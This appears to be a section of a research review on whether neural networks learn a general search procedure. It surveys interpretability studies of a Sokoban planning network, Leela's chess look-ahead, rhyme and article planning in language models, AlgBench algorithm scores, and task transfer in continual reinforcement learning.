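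Suppose a box can reach its target by going right and then down, or down and then right. At first the network represents both routes about equally strongly. In a level like this, the representation of one route soon became slightly stronger and suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections through which the directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what channels had stored from earlier steps, leaving only what the network could recompute from a single observation. The solve rate fell by 57.6% when they erased the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they erased the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the gap.

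The network also benefits from extra thinking time. Its solve rate rises by 4.7% if it receives the opening position ten times before it has to move. This is cleaner evidence than the improvement across layers in the chess network, because the same weights run each time. The network also sometimes pauses without being forced to, and its plan changes faster during those pauses. Bush and colleagues found that the internal plans and the benefit from extra time emerged together during training.

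The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where long paths are rare. When the researchers multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level, because the stronger kernels kept long paths from fading. So the method can work on much larger boards than those in training, but the network needed this change to do so, and the researchers showed it on only one level.

### Search made of local rules

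This process fits the working definition of search, since the network builds several candidate paths, discards the ones that fail and chooses among the rest. But each kernel applies only a local rule, such as extending a rightward path by one square or weakening a path that runs into a wall. The search comes from applying the same few rules many times across the whole board, which the forum essay on bags of heuristics allowed for.

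The method resembles the path-merging that Saparov and colleagues found in graph-solving transformers, because both extend many partial paths in parallel. It is less like the self-calling routine that johnswentworth predicts in the recursion argument. The researchers describe no such routine in the Sokoban network, which extends the paths for different boxes in parallel. However, their account is partial, since they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

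One reason search can emerge here may be that partial versions of it are useful. An extension kernel that reaches only three squares already solves levels where the box is close to its target, and each further square makes a few more levels solvable. Training could then improve the search steadily, as the Learnability premise requires. The studies of the finished network don't test this explanation directly.

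*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* presents the network as proof that mesa-optimizers with agent-like behaviour exist, citing its planning process and its path values, which work somewhat like a learned measure of how good each move is. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the path values don't record route length. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and then shut off competing routes. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. The network is a real example of internal preferences that only partly match the training reward, though the mismatch is harmless in Sokoban.

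The search is also closely tied to one game. Its channels represent pushes and steps in four directions, and its kernels encode what those moves do on a grid. It accepts new goals in a narrow sense, because the targets can be anywhere on the board and the backward paths start from them. But it can't represent a goal such as "trap this box in a corner" unless someone draws a target there, and it can't represent goals in chess or algebra.

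### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Leela Chess Zero's network looks ahead to future moves when it picks a move in a single forward pass. The paper uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version did not, because these seemed most likely to need more than recognizing an obvious pattern.

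The network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares. In each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues took the square where the player's second move would land and replaced its activity with activity from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, this weakened the correct first move by an amount equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square in that layer was much smaller on average.

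They also found an attention head (a component that moves information between positions) that carries information from that future square back to the square of the first move. Removing this single connection had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the player's next move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

This is strong evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them, at least in difficult tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues tested only whether Leela represents the best line of play, so their results aren't evidence that it compares several lines. They also don't claim that it looks ahead in every position.

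Critics have suggested that the network instead recognises patterns that span several moves, as a strong player may spot a familiar mating attack without working through it. Such a pattern would also depend on where the next piece will land, so interfering with that square would do damage under either explanation. One critic tested Leela on composed chess problems, which look unlike positions from ordinary games. Leela's estimated chance of winning was only slightly higher in the problems it solved than in the ones it missed, and it did no worse on long mates than on short ones. If it had calculated the mates, its estimate should have been high in the problems it solved, and it should have done worse on the longer ones. The reply was that these problems may be so hard that Leela often finds the first move partly by luck.

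Later work has supported the evidence for look-ahead but made its role less certain. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) identified more attention heads involved in it. Sandmann and colleagues found the same signs of look-ahead in puzzles where a middle layer had the winning move but the final output did not. A probe could read the player's next move in up to 79% of these unsolved puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. In 97% of these unsolved puzzles, the network rated the position after the winning move higher than the one after the move it chose.

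The training objective doesn't explain these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have pushed the network toward that move. The researchers think the positions probably never occurred in training, so the network relied on a preference for safe play that works well in ordinary games.

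Like the Sokoban network, Leela uses machinery specific to its game. Jenner and colleagues found 78 attention heads that follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks, and these heads would be little use for finding a route through a city.

### Planned words in language models

Language models are a better place to look for unified search because a single network handles many kinds of question. Most experiments on their internal planning test only whether a model prepares for a word several tokens before writing it.

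Hanna and Ameisen tested this in Qwen3 models, released in 2025, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. On sentences like the one about the accountant, only the 14-billion-weight model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". The mid-sized models often failed, but they did much better when the researchers amplified the features for the planned word fivefold. These mid-sized models seem to have had a planning mechanism that was usually too weak to affect the choice between "a" and "an".

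Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. The largest model completed about 60% of couplets with an exact rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the rest of the second line didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so although the models represented the sound they had to end on, they did little to build the line around it.

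In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found planning in a wider range of models. They studied 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. To change a planned rhyme, they calculated the average difference in a model's activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another. They then added this difference at a single token while the model wrote a couplet. In most models, the couplets then used the new rhyme about as often as the model's couplets normally rhyme.

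They also tested whether the middle of the line prepared for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the final word, then asked the model to supply a new final word. If the remaining words were chosen without regard to the rhyme, the model should match the original rhyme only by chance, but every model matched it more often than that. Hanna and Ameisen's couplet results seem to conflict with this, but their test left the first line in place, and its rhyme may have hidden a small contribution from the rest of the second line. Together, the results suggest that models do adapt a line to its ending, but only weakly.

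Maar and colleagues applied the same method to questions with one-word answers. When a question called for "an eye" and they steered the model toward "heart", it became more likely to write "a" before it reached the noun. This happened in all 23 models. It is a good example of an earlier step changing to suit the goal when only the goal is changed. But the "plan" is only one word long, and a stored association between a noun and its article could produce the same effect without any comparison of options.

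### Why readable information may go unused

A probe is trained separately from the model, so it can detect traces of a future word that no later part of the model uses.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows this with rhyming couplets in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme unusually well from activity at the line break, before the second line had begun, which looks like a plan. To test whether the models used it, Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. They did the same at the last word of the first line. The table shows how often the second line then took the new rhyme.

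| Model | Replacement at the last word | Replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. Replacing that information produced the new rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but at most 7% of the time in the other 13 models. Those models instead get the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they need it, so the information at the line break seems to be a by-product. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Each figure comes from only five pairs of couplets with 20 samples each, but the gap is too large for the small sample to matter much.

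The Sokoban studies ran into a milder version of the same problem. Probes predicted the player's movements well, but using them to change the player's next action worked only 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for editing the path channels for those movements. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlated with the plan.

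### Different circuits for different plans

Maar and colleagues tested whether language models use the same planning mechanism for rhyming and question answering, and found distinct circuits. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering a rhyme in the four couplets they examined. Those heads contributed little to question answering, where a different head seemed more important. In both circuits, though, attention heads fetch the planned word and later layers turn it into predictions.

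Hanna and Ameisen similarly describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal, and they expect a model to learn planning first for the tasks that are common and matter most to its training loss. This fits the account in which larger networks add skills roughly in order of usefulness. Their finding is probably the most direct evidence against Unity so far, but it isn't very strong, because choosing an article or a rhyme doesn't obviously require search. A model could have separate small circuits for these tasks and still use one search for routes and proofs.

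These models are also small by current standards, and they answered without written reasoning. Planning improved with size in both studies, so larger models may plan further ahead in a single pass.

### Uneven scores across algorithms

Another way to look for unity is to compare a model's performance on problems that need different methods. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 3,000 new problems for *AlgBench*, each designed to need exactly one of 27 algorithms. They tested 25 models, allowing up to 32,000 tokens per answer.

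The table gives average scores for four of the six groups of algorithms. "Basic" methods include recursion and exhaustive search. "Local" methods make the best choice at each step. "Global" methods, such as dynamic programming, combine the solutions of overlapping subproblems. The last column covers A* and a memory-saving variant.

| Model | Released | Basic | Local | Global | A* and variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
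| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | December 2025 | 92% | 69% | 49% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 89% | 63% | 43% | 30% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 77% | 71% | 48% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 82% | 56% | 38% | 53% |

Much stronger models have come out since, so the size of these gaps is probably out of date. The unevenness of scores within a single model is what matters for Unity. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 87% on exhaustive search but 39% on standard A*, although both are forms of search. Within the global group, its scores ranged from 18% to 65%.

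Even a shared search could produce the kind of gap shown in the table, because a search can only be as good as the knowledge it works with, and small differences in knowledge can have large effects. Suppose a model uses the same search everywhere, and every problem takes ten steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time in one domain and 93% of the time in another, it will solve about 90% of the problems in the first and about 48% in the second.

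The errors fit this explanation fairly well. On the global problems, models often designed a correct algorithm, started carrying it out, then dropped it for a worse idea. This suggests that they have trouble carrying out long, exact procedures as well as finding them. The prompts also specified which algorithm to use, so the benchmark measures how well models apply a given method more than whether they would come up with a search on their own.

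Sun, Yu and colleagues blame reinforcement learning that rewards a model for solving problems without teaching it the ideas behind the algorithms. Their explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, because they didn't train a model the way they recommend.

Their comparison of Qwen3 models with 4 to 235 billion weights is slightly better evidence about Unity. If all the groups relied on one search, improving that search should raise scores in all of them. Larger models gained more than 120% over the smallest model on local methods, but very little on global methods or A*. Scores on basic methods were already high, which explains the lack of progress there. The lack of progress on the hardest groups is harder to reconcile with a shared search, though the length of those problems may be what held the larger models back.

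### Transfer to new tasks

A shared search should also make new tasks easier to learn. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested how task diversity affects an agent that keeps learning as its tasks change. The agents had to make a goal object by collecting other objects and combining or transforming them in the right order. The rules for combining objects never changed, but the researchers could vary the map, the objects and the order of the subgoals.

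They trained an agent on one set of tasks, moved it to another, and measured how far its success rate dropped. For example, an agent that finished the first set at 80% and began the second at 50% would have a gap of −30 points. As the first set became more diverse, the gap shrank toward zero. This held even when the new tasks required a different order of subgoals, so the agents had learned something more general than a fixed sequence of actions.

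In a longer experiment, the agents went through ten sets of tasks in a row. With 16 maps and 16 subgoal structures per set, the success rate at the end of each set rose from about 69% on the first to 94% on the last. With 256 of each, it rose only from 79% to 81% after the third set. Larger networks, a transformer and three continual-learning methods did not remove this plateau. The plateau also appeared in Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles.

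Meanwhile, the agents with the most diverse training kept getting better at tasks they no longer practised. Their success rate on the first set rose from 77% just after training on it to 93% after training on the tenth. Seth and colleagues take this to mean that the agents kept learning what the tasks had in common but became worse at learning what was specific to each new set.

The results give Unity some support, since diversity produced skills that carried over to new tasks. But an agent with a complete general search and full knowledge of how objects combine should have solved new subgoal structures at once. General knowledge alone should also have produced about equal scores on the first and last sets, but the agent scored 93% and 81%. Some of what it learned must have favoured the tasks it met early, which is close to the researchers' suggestion that early experience biases later learning.

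They didn't examine the agents' internals, so it isn't clear that the agents searched at all. The limit could also come from what the agents knew about particular objects. The result resembles that of *RL Grokking Recipe*, where a model could combine practised skills in new ways but almost always failed when a problem needed qualitatively new behaviour.

### Which tests researchers have run

The table applies the tests for unified search to each case.

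| Case | Different goal | More time with the same weights | One mechanism for unrelated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Plans for any target position, but only for this kind of goal | Helps | Not tested, one game only |
| Leela's chess network | Not tested | Not possible in one forward pass | Not tested, one game only |
| Language models planning a word | The planned word and some earlier words change | Not tested | Different circuits for rhymes and answers |
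| Models in AlgBench | Not tested internally | Not tested | Scores only, which can't settle it |
| Agents with changing tasks | Success carries over to new goals, but other things change too | Not tested | Not tested internally |

The Sokoban network comes closest to passing the first two tests, but the third can't be applied to it because it has played only one game. These studies did apply the third test to language models, but on rhymes and articles, which may not need search, rather than on problems such as finding routes and proofs.

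A model trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning would be the best candidate for that experiment. In ordinary text prediction, a model that fails to plan for "accountant" still sees the correct "an" in the training text before predicting the next word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, so planning ahead helps more. Such models also write out the same steps of proposing, checking and backtracking on many subjects. That could be one search that draws on different knowledge, or separate skills written up in a shared style, and only experiments on the model's internal workings could tell which.
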